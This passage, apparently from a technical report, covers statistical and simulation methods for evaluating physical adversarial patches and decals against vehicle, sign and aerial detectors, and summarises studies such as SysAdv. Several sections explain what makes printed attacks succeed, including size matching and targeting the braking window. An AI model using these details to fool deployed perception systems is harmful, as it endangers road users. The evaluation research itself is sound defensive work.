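The truth usually lies somewhere between these extremes. An approximate number of independent runs is

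$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

where *m* is the number of runs in each cluster and *r* is the correlation between results in the same cluster. With three pairs per pose and a correlation of 0.5, the 21 pairs count as 10.5, and the limit is about 25%.

The decal study also shows how one cluster can create an apparent effect. RetinaNet's confidence fell by 0.024 on average when the decal was present, and the 95% interval, from 0.001 to 0.067, excluded zero. However, confidence fell by an average of 0.150 in one pose and 0.003 across the others.

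Frames of a video are clustered in the same way. A car that films a sign for ten seconds may record 300 frames, but they all share the same sticker, path and lighting. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, treats the whole run as the unit of analysis because each job depends on the state left by earlier jobs.

When the number of frames differs between runs, evaluators can use a cluster bootstrap. They draw as many runs as the original test had, at random and with replacement, and keep every frame from each. They calculate the success rate, repeat this thousands of times, and take the middle 95% of the rates as the interval. *RAVEN-Bench* (2026) does this with 100 pairs of visible and infrared aerial videos, keeping all twelve questions about a pair together. In *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026), which had 27,000 trials from 704 videos, resampling whole videos made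 intervals up to 2.12 times as wide, so for the worst-affected figure the trials gave about as much precision as 6,000 independent ones.

The bootstrap can't make up for having very few clusters. Shrestha and colleagues resampled their three test vehicles and described the resulting intervals as conservative. But a resample has a 1 in 27 chance (3.7%) of consisting entirely of the least affected vehicle, and the same chance of consisting entirely of the most affected. That is more than the 2.5% cut off at each end, so the "95%" interval runs from the rate on the least affected vehicle to the rate on the most affected. Three vehicles picked at random from all vehicles have a one in four chance of all being more susceptible than the typical vehicle or all being less so. For vehicles in general, the interval's coverage is therefore closer to 75% than to 95%, and rendering more images of the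 same three vehicles would not improve it.

### Pairs and controls

Pairing makes better use of scarce runs. In a paired design, such as the blocks of passes on a range, evaluators compare the adversarial object and the control case by case. Only cases in which exactly one of the two objects causes a miss provide evidence of a difference between them.

In the earlier invented example, an adversarial sticker hid 30 of 120 attackable signs and a grey one hid 24. If 22 of the signs were hidden by both stickers, the comparison rests on the 8 signs that only the adversarial sticker hid and the 2 that only the grey one hid. The net attack success is 5%, with a margin of about 5 percentage points either way, so it doesn't clearly differ from zero. If the evaluators had used two separate sets of 120 signs, the margin would have been about 10.5 points, and they would have needed roughly four times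 as many runs to match the paired result's precision.

Unpaired comparisons need large samples. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a test needs about 356 independent trials of each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70%. In the decal study, FCOS missed 5.3% of vehicles with the adversarial decal and 4.9% with the control. By the same formula, detecting a difference that small would take about 47,000 independent cases for each decal.

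About nine tenths of the 5.3% against FCOS came from putting any decal on the vehicle, and without the control a reader would credit all of it to the printed pattern. Shrestha and colleagues put this share at between one half and nine tenths across their detectors, but their figures for Faster R-CNN give a little over a third. The physical pairs compared the decal only with a bare vehicle, so even a success there would not have shown that the pattern mattered.

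The choice of control can change the net success rate. On SegFormer-B0, a plain grey square of the same size had a success rate of 8.2%, compared with 0.1% for the cargo marking. The adversarial decal's net success falls from 12.7% to 4.5% when the grey square is the control. The cargo marking probably scores lower because it looks like part of a truck and helps the network recognise one. In *Detect and Suppress* (2026), an ordinary picture of a robot gripper disrupted a robot more than an optimised patch did. In one setting, the robot completed 30.4% of its tasks with the picture in view and 46.8% with the patch. It is therefore worth testing a grey shape, random noise and a realistic picture as controls, and naming the control next to every net figure.

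Subtracting the control's failure rate can understate a patch's effect when the control itself causes many failures. Suppose a grey patch hides 40 of 100 people and an adversarial patch hides the same 40 and 30 more. The net rate is 30%, but the adversarial pattern hid half of the 60 people the model could still detect behind the grey patch. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, therefore count only images in which the model still finds the person behind a grey patch. Across eleven models and 331 images, the resulting rates ranged from 9% to 78%. The measure suits comparisons between models, but each model has its own set of remaining images, and a small set gives an uncertain rate. The study used digital patches, not printed ones.

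### When the attack is at fault

All these limits assume that the attack worked as intended. Shrestha and colleagues computed separate decals against two networks that share most of their design. UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T uses convolutions, and UPerNet-Swin-T uses windowed attention. With full access to each network, the attack had a net success rate of 11.5% on UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T. On UPerNet-Swin-T its success rate was 0.5%, hardly more than the control's 0.3%.

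The attack's loss, which the optimisation was supposed to reduce, rose by 8% on the network with windowed attention but fell by 12% on the ConvNeXt network. The apparent protection against decals may therefore reflect a failed optimisation rather than an effect of windowed attention. Sampling error could not explain the result, because the test included 1,879 attackable images.

The fault lay partly in the attack's objective, which was to lower the probability that each pixel belonged to a vehicle. When a network is almost certain, a small change to the decal barely moves that probability, so the optimiser gets almost no guidance on the pixels that most need changing. The researchers switched to log-odds, which keep providing guidance as certainty grows, and changed how the program chose the ink for each region. The repaired attack reached a net success of 5.6% on the Swin network and 15.2%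 on the other. The Swin network still seems less vulnerable, but each figure comes from a single run of the optimiser.

They also tested the attack under easier conditions by computing a separate printable decal for each of 24 overhead images. Every one succeeded, while the single decal meant for all vehicles succeeded on 42% of the same images. The method could therefore defeat SegFormer-B0, and much of the lower rate came from requiring one decal to work on every vehicle.

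A finished decal is only one of many that the optimiser could have produced. Three runs from different random starting points gave success rates between 12.7% and 17.2% on SegFormer-B0. Three further decals, with palettes matched in number of colours, lightness and colour strength but not in hue, ranged from 3.5% to 13.6%. After one run of each, printable colours seemed to work better than idealised ones on all six conventional segmentation networks, but the advantage held up on only three after repeated runs. Testing a decal on more images can't reveal this variation, so evaluators have to repeat the construction of the attack as well as the test.

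### Testing many attacks and reporting the best

Evaluators need fresh runs to confirm the highest success rate among many attacks or the worst result among many weather conditions. If 20 attacks each have a true success rate of 20% and evaluators run each one 50 times, the highest measured rate will be about 31% on average, by chance alone. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found the same upward bias when researchers tune several versions of a language-model system and report the best version's score.

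Testing many attacks also makes false discoveries more likely. If thirteen independent comparisons each have a 5% chance of showing an effect that doesn't exist, the chance of at least one false alarm is 49%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons, which lowers the threshold for each of the thirteen to about 0.4%. Evaluators must count every variant they tried, including those they dropped. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026), which addresses the same problem in AI leaderboards, requires fixing the maximum number of variants in advance.

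The correction makes real effects harder to detect. *AnyRank* (2026) notes, for robots, that the number of pairwise comparisons grows with the square of the number of systems. Comparing eleven networks with one another therefore takes 55 tests. It is usually better to name one or two main comparisons beforehand and treat the rest as exploratory.

If each of ten attacks fails in 21 independent runs, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that none of them succeeds more than 13.3% of the time. This claim needs no correction for the number of attacks. It would be wrong only if the strongest attack had a success rate above 13.3%, and such an attack would have at most a 5% chance of failing all 21 runs.

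### Using simulated runs to sharpen physical ones

Simulated runs usually far outnumber physical ones, so if the two were pooled, the simulator's errors would outweigh the physical results. The method of control variates uses the simulation only to correct for chance variation in the physical sample.

The evaluators simulate each of the *n* physical runs, and they also simulate many other cases. The combined estimate is

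$$\hat\mu = \bar{F} + \beta\,(\bar{G}_{\text{other}} - \bar{G}_{\text{paired}})$$

where *F̄* is the average physical result, *Ḡ* with the label "paired" is the average simulated result for the same cases, and the other *Ḡ* is the average over the additional simulations. The weight β depends on how closely the two kinds of result move together. A constant bias in the simulator cancels out, because it affects both simulated averages.

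For example, suppose a team tests a sticker on 20 attackable approaches to a sign, running each approach both physically and in simulation. The sticker hides the sign in 6 of the physical runs, and in simulation it hides the sign in the same 6 and 2 others. The correlation between the paired results is 0.80. In 1,000 further simulated approaches, the sticker succeeds 34% of the time, compared with 40% in the paired ones, so the 20 physical cases were probably a little easier for the attacker than average. With β at about 0.74, the estimated physical success rate falls from 30% to 30% + 0.74 × (34% − 40%), or 25.6%.

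The gain in precision depends on the correlation ρ. With unlimited simulations, *n* physical runs carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{equivalent}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

runs without simulation. For 20 runs and a correlation of 0.8, this is 20/0.36, or about 56. If there are *k* additional simulations, ρ² is multiplied by *k*/(*k* + *n*), according to the formula in Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*. The 20 runs are then worth about 54 with 1,000 extra simulations and 43 with 100.

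Simulated and physical results have to correlate case by case, not just match on average. Yuan and Zhang found close overall agreement between rendered and printed patches, but that doesn't show that their renderings could be used this way. The physical cases must also be a random sample of the simulated ones. The mix of strong, borderline and random attacks that suits a range test is not such a sample, so evaluators who use it must weight each case to account for how likely they were to choose it. The runs must be independent, and the software and the adversarial object must be the same in the simulated and physical runs. Nobody should have tuned the simulator on the paired runs, because that would inflate the correlation.

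With small samples, the correlation is also hard to estimate, because evaluators have to use the same few runs. An observed correlation of 0.8 in 20 pairs is compatible with a true value from about 0.55 to 0.92, so the 20 runs could be as informative as 29 runs or nearly 130. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that using a weakly correlated simulator can make the estimate worse. For normally distributed results, the simulator helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 runs. The paper also found that using the same runs to choose the weight and calculate the uncertainty tends to make intervals too narrow. Splitting the runs into halves, and using each half to set the weight for the other, avoids this but raises the threshold to about 0.35.

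Their analysis concerns prediction-powered inference, a closely related method for combining a few reliable labels with many machine predictions. The basic version sets β to 1, so it helps only if the differences between paired physical and simulated results vary less than the physical results themselves.

Both methods already have uses in vehicle and robot testing. Luo and colleagues, at the chipmaker NVIDIA, paired 138 real drives through intersections with reconstructions of the same drives and added 781 simulated ones. The closest distance to another vehicle had a correlation of 0.995 between the real drives and their reconstructions, and they calculated that matching the combined precision with real drives alone would take 807 of them. On a four-legged robot, where the correlation was only 0.07, simulation contributed almost nothing.

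Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. To raise the correlation between simulation and the physical trials, they simulated each trial from 20 slightly different starting positions and averaged the results. This technique would also suit tests of approaches to a sign.

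| Correlation between paired results | Physical trials saved |
|---|---|
| 0.72 | Over 25% |
| 0.59 | Over 20% |
| About −0.05 | None |

At a correlation of 0.72, the control-variate formula predicts a saving of almost half. The actual saving was smaller partly because Badithela and colleagues used intervals that are guaranteed to hold in small samples. The ordinary control-variate intervals they tried contained the true value less often than they should have. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies prediction-powered inference to robot manipulation with simulations built by Gaussian splatting, so evaluators who have reconstructed a test site could do something similar.

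These methods are harder to apply to attack tests than to distances between cars, because a sign is either detected or missed. In the sticker example, the simulation predicted every physical success, but it also predicted two that didn't occur, which limited the correlation to 0.80. The methods also estimate an average over all cases, so they don't make the estimate for the worst distance or angle more precise.

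Simulated outcomes could not have helped with the decals, because none of the 21 physical attacks succeeded. The physical outcomes therefore didn't vary, and their correlation with the simulated ones can't be calculated. RetinaNet's confidence scores did vary, and a future test could combine them with simulated scores, although a lower score doesn't mean the detector missed the vehicle.

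## Checking the simulation against physical measurements

Evaluators need to know how closely a simulation reproduces physical runs before they use it to select, supplement or replace them. They run the same cases in simulation and physically, then compare the results at four levels. The table uses invented figures for a car approaching a stop sign with an adversarial sticker.

| Level | What the evaluators compare | Simulation | Reality |
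|---|---|---|---|
| Raw signal | Contrast of the sticker in the camera image | 40% | 25% |
| Detected objects | Distance at which the car detects the sign | 38 m | 34 m |
| System behaviour | Distance at which the car starts to brake | 33 m | 30 m |
| Test verdict | Whether the car stops before the line | Pass | Pass |

The size of a difference at one level doesn't determine its effect on the next. If the car needs 26 metres to stop, it passes whether it detects the sign at 60 metres or at 45. But if it detects the sign at 27 metres in simulation and at 25 in reality, it passes only in simulation, although the gap is 2 metres rather than 15.

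Simulated and real signals can still differ when the detector gives the same result on both. A renderer may make a sticker too sharp and the whole image too dark, and the two errors may cancel out for one version of the detector but not after a software update. Agreement in the raw signal is more durable because it doesn't depend on the software that processes it.

Closed-loop runs are harder to compare. If the real car brakes half a second earlier than the simulated one, their cameras are in different places from then on and the images no longer correspond. Evaluators can first drive the real car along a fixed path, replay that path in the simulator, and compare signals and detections. They can then let both cars respond freely and compare behaviour and verdicts.

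### Comparing signals and objects: a radar example

In *A Multi-Layered Approach for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap of Radar Perception*, Ngo, Bauer and Resch (2021) compared three radar simulations with a real radar. They drove vehicles on a proving ground while satellite receivers and motion sensors recorded the vehicles' exact positions. They then reproduced the drives in simulation and ran the real and simulated radar points through the same tracking software.

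The simplest model, called "ideal," places points along the outline of every vehicle in the radar's view and adds no measurement errors. The data-driven model draws points at random from patterns fitted to real radar measurements of vehicles. The ray-tracing model, built in CARLA, follows virtual rays to the objects they hit, calculates how strong each reflection is, and keeps only those that stand out from the noise.

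Ngo and colleagues scored each model at four "fidelity levels". Two concern the radar points and two the tracked objects, so the method covers the first two rows of the stop-sign table but not behaviour or verdicts. One measure for the points is

$$D_{pp}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\min_{n}\lVert x_m - y_n\rVert$$

where *X* is the real point cloud, with *M* points, and *Y* the simulated one. The formula takes the distance from each real point to the nearest simulated point and averages these distances. Suppose the real radar records points at 20, 20.5 and 24 metres and the simulation produces only the first two. Measured from the real points, the average is 3.5/3, or about 1.2 metres. Measured from the simulated points, it is zero, because each has an exact match. Ngo and colleagues therefore use the worse of the two directions. Otherwise a simulation could leave out part of a vehicle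 and still get a perfect score.

They also calculate the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points of one cloud would have to move to form the other. To locate the errors, they calculate it separately for distance, direction and speed, and compare the number of points. For the tracked objects, they measure how well the boxes overlap, how far apart the estimated positions are, and whether the number of objects is right.

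They scale every measure from 0 (no deviation) to 1, average the measures within each level, and then average the four levels. The table shows these averages, calculated from the published values, for a vehicle driving a figure of eight in front of a stationary radar.

| Level | Ideal | Data-driven | Ray-tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked objects, overall | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Tracked objects, by property | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
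| Radar points, overall | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Radar points, by property | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Average of the four levels | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The ideal model did best on overall tracking because its boxes overlapped most with those from the real radar, but its points were the least realistic. An evaluator who looked only at the tracking score might choose it, but it would be useless for testing decoys. Its points depend only on a vehicle's outline, so adding a metal corner reflector wouldn't change them. The data-driven model reproduces ordinary vehicles well but contains no information about materials, so it can't show what a radar-absorbing cover would do.

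Across eight scenarios, the ray-tracing model usually had the smallest overall gap, but the data-driven model did best when several vehicles crossed in front of the radar. The gaps were larger with several vehicles than with one, probably because the models leave out echoes that bounce off more than one surface.

Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over a whole run may lose information. This matters for adversarial tests because an attack that hides a car for half a second barely changes a one-minute average. The combined score is useful for ranking simulations, but it can't show whether any of them is good enough, because the method doesn't establish whether a simulation that scores 0.23 would lead to a wrong verdict.

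### The Army's seeker comparison

The US Army's Aviation and Missile Command made a similar comparison earlier for missile seekers, using infrared data recorded on a bench and data from captive flights, in which an aircraft carries the seeker. The engineers also checked the bench in stages, from the computed heat signature of the target, through the output of the scene generator and the energy leaving the projector, to the response of the seeker. Checking in stages makes faults easier to find. For example, if the generated image is right but the projected energy is too low, the fault is in the projector rather than the target model.

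Captive-flight data also let the engineers judge how much a known flaw mattered for a particular seeker and its algorithms. For example, a projector that can't reach a flare's full temperature may be adequate for a seeker whose sensor saturates below that temperature, but would be inadequate for one that recognises flares by their extreme brightness.

A captive seeker doesn't steer the aircraft carrying it, so captive flights can validate its signals and tracking but not its closed-loop guidance. The flights also miss the last moments of an attack, when the target fills the seeker's view, because the aircraft has to turn away before then.

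### The verdict table

The most direct way to check a simulation is to compare its pass and fail verdicts with those from physical runs, case by case. Suppose evaluators run 100 matched cases, of which 30 fail in simulation, 12 fail in the physical runs, and 9 fail in both.

| | Fails in reality | Passes in reality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 9 | 21 (false alarms) | 30 |
| Passes in simulation | 3 (missed failures) | 67 | 70 |
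| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

The verdicts agree in 76 cases, but high agreement alone doesn't show that the simulator can find failures. A simulator that passed every case would agree in 88 and find none. Two unrelated sets of verdicts with these failure rates would agree in about 65.

Whether the simulation is good enough depends on its use. It helps choose what to test outdoors, because range tests of only the 30 cases that failed in simulation would reveal 9 of the 12 real failures. It estimates the failure rate poorly, giving 30% instead of 12%. Replacing physical tests with it would be risky, since 3 of the 70 cases that passed in simulation (4%) fail in reality. These figures are also uncertain because there are so few cases, and the 95% interval for the share of real failures that the simulation finds runs from about 43% to 95%.

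Evaluators could miss fewer failures by using a stricter simulated test, such as one that requires detection 5 metres before the stopping distance, but false alarms would probably increase. In their mapping of research on the reality gap, Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of error and stating which one a method is meant to reduce.

The evaluators can fill in this table only if they physically run some of the cases that passed in simulation. They can run the 30 simulated failures and a random 20 of the 70 passes instead of all 100 cases. Each of the 20 represents 3.5 cases, so one physical failure among them suggests that the simulation missed three or four failures in all.

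Some disagreement between simulated and physical results comes from chance. If a car tends to detect a sign close to its stopping distance, two physical runs of the same case may give different verdicts. Evaluators can repeat some of the physical cases to measure how often this happens, and they shouldn't attribute that share of the disagreement to the simulator.

Equal failure rates can conceal complete disagreement. Suppose that in another 100 cases, the simulation and the physical runs each show 12 failures.

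| | The same 12 cases fail | Different cases fail |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in simulation | 12% | 12% |
| Failure rate in reality | 12% | 12% |
| Failures in both | 12 | 0 |
| False alarms | 0 | 12 |
| Missed failures | 0 | 12 |

In the last column, the simulated failures might all occur in fog and the real ones under a low sun. An engineer who relied on the simulation would add a sensor that works in fog and fix none of the real failures. The matching averages in the AdvScene study do not show whether the simulated and real failures occurred under the same conditions.

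For an attack, the table should include only cases that can be attacked both in simulation and in reality. The size-matched control needs a separate table.

### What researchers have checked

Few studies of the reality gap cover every step from sensor signal to test verdict. The October 2026 mapping by Lambertenghi and colleagues covers 235 studies of automated driving, of which 179 (76%) try to reduce the gap. The mapping found that 222 (94%) include some form of validation or measurement, but this includes weak forms, such as judging by eye whether images look realistic. Only 132 (56%) compare simulation directly with reality.

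The mapping sorts most of the measurements into four groups: sensor data and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies use measurements from two or more groups, nine from three or more, and three from all four. Eight studies report pass/fail or disengagement rates.

The three studies don't necessarily link signal errors to verdicts, because a study can measure image quality and collisions without testing whether one affects the other. Other studies may establish such a link, and Lambertenghi and colleagues say they can't tell from their data how many studies do. They call for public sets of paired simulated and physical runs with the full pass/fail table, including cases close to the pass mark.

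Until such sets exist, a claim that someone has "validated" a simulator is weak evidence that its results are right. Readers need to know which level the validation covered and whether it included attacks.

### Why ordinary scenes are not enough

A simulator can reproduce ordinary scenes accurately and still be wrong about attacks, partly because an adversarial pattern may depend on details that hardly affect the detection of normal objects. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a patch that disrupted a detector when pasted into a satellite image, but lost its effect when either the patch or the image was shrunk to 89.5% of its original size. A simulator that draws objects 10% too small could therefore pass a test with ordinary cars and still give the wrong result for the patch.

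*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, by Woo and Lee, shows how much a pattern's smoothness affects detection. They computed patterned strips to surround a car, with different penalties for abrupt colour changes, and pasted them into aerial photographs. Strips computed with a mild penalty lowered the detection score by about 80%. Those computed with the strongest penalty were almost a single colour and lowered it by 47%. Strips computed with no penalty lowered it by only 33%, so the most detailed pattern isn't necessarily the most effective.

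Another reason to check the simulation against physical measurements is that a search for the worst case also finds the simulator's own faults. Suppose a simulator covers 1,000 conditions, 20 of which cause real failures. It reproduces all 20 but also shows false failures in another 10, perhaps because the renderer makes a pattern flicker. The simulator is right in 99% of conditions, so a check on 50 random ones would probably find at most one fault. But a search for failures would return all 30, and a third of them would be false.

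An attack algorithm can make simulator errors worse, because it adjusts the pattern to whatever lowers the perception system's score in the simulator. If the renderer shows detail that a real lens would blur, the algorithm may build the attack around that detail. The printed pattern then fails, and the evaluators may wrongly conclude that the system is robust, even though a pattern computed with a better renderer would have worked.

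### How to validate for attacks

The basic remedy is to photograph the clean object, the size-matched control and the adversarial object from the same measured positions, then render all three from those positions. Evaluators should compare the change that the adversarial object causes in the photographs and in the renderings, not just the images themselves. If it lowers the detector's confidence by 0.30 in the photographs but by only 0.05 in the renderings, the simulator is missing most of the effect, even if all the images look realistic. The REAP study includes a small set of such photographs, 44 pairs showing signs, but without the size-matched control.

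Evaluators also need to check the simulator against attacks that played no part in adjusting it. They should split the data by attack rather than by photograph, because the check is too easy if another photograph of the same patch helped to set the renderer's colours. With twelve printed patches, for example, they could use eight for calibration and keep four for the check, including at least one made with a different attack method and one printed on a different material. Once they use the results from those four to improve the simulator, they need new patches for the next check.

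Replaying the worst simulated cases physically shows which failures also occur in reality. Before testing outdoors, evaluators can screen out obvious simulation faults by moving the virtual camera by a centimetre or rendering the scene with different software. A failure that disappears after such a change probably comes from the renderer, but one that persists still needs a physical test because, as Lambertenghi and colleagues point out, agreement between simulators doesn't prove agreement with reality.

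If the evaluators physically replay the ten worst cases from simulation and only four fail, they should find out why the other six didn't, correct the simulator and repeat the search. They should also replay some randomly chosen cases that passed in simulation.

### Do digital attacks survive printing?

Hartnett and colleagues concluded that printed patches were entirely ineffective in overhead images, while *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes them as a realistic threat. The experiments differed so much that both results could be correct.

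Hartnett and colleagues recorded 22 drone videos of a Jeep on a desert property in California, mostly from 400 feet (122 metres), with patches on the Jeep or on the ground. The patches were meant to produce false detections and suppress the detection of real objects nearby. In digital tests, the larger patch cut one detector's accuracy from 0.45 to zero, while a random pattern of the same size cut it to 0.27. In the videos, the researchers found no frame in which a printed patch worked as intended.

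They checked several possible causes. Close-up phone photographs of the patches did produce false detections, so printing hadn't destroyed the patterns. A patch pasted digitally into a desert image also worked, so the scenery was probably not the cause. They suspected a mismatch in size. One patch was 160 pixels wide and computed for satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 cm, so it corresponded to a sheet 48 metres wide. The printed sheet was 1.2 metres wide, about a fortieth of that width. They varied the size while computing one of the patches, but only between half and double.

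Du and colleagues filmed cars from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. They computed the patches on photographs of the same two sites, scaling each patch to roughly its printed size and varying rotation, brightness and contrast. One design was a sheet about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car's roof, and the other was three strips on the ground around the car. The table shows the average reduction in the detection score.

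| Patch and site | Pasted into photographs | Random pattern, pasted | Printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof sheet, street, 40 m | 71% | 29% | 66–80% |
| Strips, street, 40 m | 81% | 22% | 25% and 57% |
| Roof sheet, car park, 60 m | 88% | 51% | 25%, 49% and 79% |

On the street, the printed roof sheet worked about as well as it had in the digital test. The printed strips lost much of their effect, perhaps because that effect depended on their exact position around the car. In the car park, the result varied widely among the three cars.

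Du and colleagues didn't test a printed random pattern, so their results don't show how much of the physical effect came from the adversarial design. For two of the three cars in the car park, the printed sheet lowered the score no more than a random pattern did in the digital test. A 25% reduction may be too small to hide a car, and a test from 60 metres is weak support for the paper's claim that such patches threaten satellite image analysis.

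*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, by Woo and Lee, provides no independent physical evidence for either side. It credits its table of physical results to Du and colleagues, and its number of video frames, 7,351, also matches theirs. It concludes that patches still work when printed and reports no general loss of effect, but it finds that the strips work best in digital tests and the roof sheet works best outdoors.

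The paper's new digital results show why a printed control is needed. The detector's accuracy was 56% without a patch, 20% with a random roof patch and 6% with the optimised one, so covering the roof with a random pattern accounted for about 70% of the drop.

In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present AdvAD, a method that computes one patch against two detectors at once so that it will also work on others. In the digital tests, average accuracy on one set of photographs was 28% with the AdvAD patch, compared with 50% to 56% with white, grey or random patches. They also report high success rates in the physical world, but give no numerical rate, distances or printed controls. Their evidence is a set of example pictures, which show that the attack can work but not how often. Some of the pictures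 show printouts of whole images that already contained the patch, which tests printing and photography but not a patch on a real object.

| | Hartnett and colleagues | Du and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Mostly 122 m | 40 m and 60 m | Not stated |
| Patch size during computation | Up to 40 times the printed size | Close to the printed size | A fixed share of the object's size |
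| Images used to compute the patch | Other places | The test sites | A public set of photographs |
| Harmless printed control | None | None | None |
| Physical result | No frame with the intended effect | Detection score 25–80% lower | Example pictures of successful attacks |

*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) also reports that printed patches succeeded in scaled-down experiments. The 21 failed attacks in the decal study don't contradict this result, because they are compatible with a success rate of up to 13%.

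The results most likely conflict because Du and colleagues computed their patches for the right size and place, and Hartnett and colleagues did not. The greater distance probably also contributed. The two teams attacked different detectors and counted different effects as success, so we can't tell from these studies alone how much each factor mattered.

As in the decal study, applying a fixed discount to simulated results to account for printing would be misleading. In Du and colleagues' results, the roof sheet on the street needed almost no discount, while the strips needed a large one.

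A direct comparison could settle much of the dispute. Researchers could print both teams' patches, a version of the Hartnett patch recomputed for its printed size, and random patterns of the same sizes. They could then film them all at one site from 40, 60 and 120 metres and run both detectors on the footage. If the recomputed patch worked at 60 metres and the original didn't, size would be the main cause of the original's failure. If both failed at 120 metres while the detectors still found the unpatched car, distance would limit the attack.

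## From missed detections to the behaviour of a fielded system

Even if a printed attack makes the real detector miss a stop sign, the car may still stop. At 30 mph (48 km/h), a car whose camera records 20 frames a second travels only 67 cm between frames, so the detector has dozens of chances to find the sign. Several later stages can correct an error, but each can also make it worse.

| Stage | How it can prevent harm | How it can contribute to harm |
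|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Keeps an object on the list through a few missed frames | Keeps a false object on the list |
| Memory | Retains a sign until the car has passed it | Retains a false sign for just as long |
| Sensor fusion | Another sensor may detect what the camera missed | May reject a correct detection that no other sensor confirms |
| Map | Supplies a sign that the camera missed | May be out of date |
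| Planning | Can slow the car when detections are uncertain | May brake hard for a brief false detection |
| Braking distance | A late detection may still leave room to stop | The same detection comes too late at a higher speed |
| Human operator | May notice the error and take over | May trust the system or have too little time |

At 30 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 20 metres before braking, so a driver who waits to see whether the car will stop by itself will probably brake too late. A drone operator who approves targets on a screen may have more time, but a decoy that fools the detector may also fool the operator.

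### Why successful attacks on detectors caused no violations

Early studies of adversarial stop signs counted missed frames and didn't test what the car would do. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tried to find out. They obtained full-size printed signs for three published attacks (RP₂, SIB and FTE) and filmed them with a phone from the driving lane, 45 to 4 metres away. They then ran the videos through the detectors the attacks targeted and recorded how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance bands.

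Next, they drove a simulated car towards a stop sign. The simulator supplied correct detections, and a program deleted some of them at random to match the measured miss rates. If a detector had missed the printed sign in 60% of the frames in one band, the program deleted 60% of the detections in that band. The remaining detections went to a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo and standard controllers. This method avoids rendering the adversarial pattern, and the test is still closed-loop because the car's braking affects how long it spends in each band.

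Across five pairings of attack and detector, the detectors missed the sign in an average of 45% of frames. Yet Wang and colleagues report that the car never crossed the stop line in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

| Distance | YOLO v3, clean sign | YOLO v3, SIB attack | YOLO v2, clean sign | YOLO v2, RP₂ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 58% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
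| 10–15 m | 100% | 100% | 71% | 76% |
| 15–20 m | 100% | 90% | 31% | 35% |
| 20–25 m | 80% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| 25–30 m | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The simulated car needed about 15 metres to stop from 30 mph. Between 20 and 15 metres, YOLO v3 still detected the SIB sign in 90% of frames, so the tracker had registered the sign before the car had to brake. With Apollo's settings, a tracker accepts an object after 4 consecutive detections and drops it after 6 consecutive misses, so a few later misses don't remove the sign. If the detector has an independent 10% chance of missing the sign in each frame, the chance that it misses the sign in all of six given frames is one in a million.

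The simulation treated misses as independent, but on a road they probably cluster, so six in a row would be much more common. The simulation may therefore have made the attacks look weaker than they are.

RP₂, on the other hand, looked stronger than it was. Its 71% success rate is an average over all nine bands, and the detection rates that Wang and colleagues published show that YOLO v2 also missed the clean sign in five of them. In the other four bands, the attack lowered the average detection rate only from 76% to 65%.

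### What the improved attack changed

Wang and colleagues blamed part of the failure on how earlier researchers had computed their patterns. Those researchers had optimised the patterns on signs of many sizes in the image, with every size equally common. In a real approach, the sign's width in pixels is

$$s = \frac{Lf}{D}$$

where *L* is its real width, *f* the focal length in pixels and *D* the distance. At constant speed, the number of frames at each size is therefore proportional to 1/*s*². A sign that is 25 pixels wide at 30 metres is 50 wide at 15 metres and 100 wide at 7.5 metres. The car spends twice as long in the 25–50 pixel range as in the 50–100 range, although the second range contains twice as many sizes.

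The earlier patterns also did not account for braking distance. To make the car run the sign, an attack has to hide the sign between the point where the car would first detect it and the point where the car must start to brake.

The improved attack, SysAdv, uses a realistic mix of sizes and concentrates on this critical range. The table shows the share of ten simulated runs in which the car crossed the stop line. It includes only cases in which the car always stopped for a clean sign.

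| Attack and detector | Speed | Original attack | With SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ on YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10%, after a further change to the pattern |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The average violation rate rose from zero to about 70%. For FTE on YOLO v5, the share of missed frames rose only from 41% to 62%, so a moderate increase in missed frames can change a car from always stopping to never stopping.

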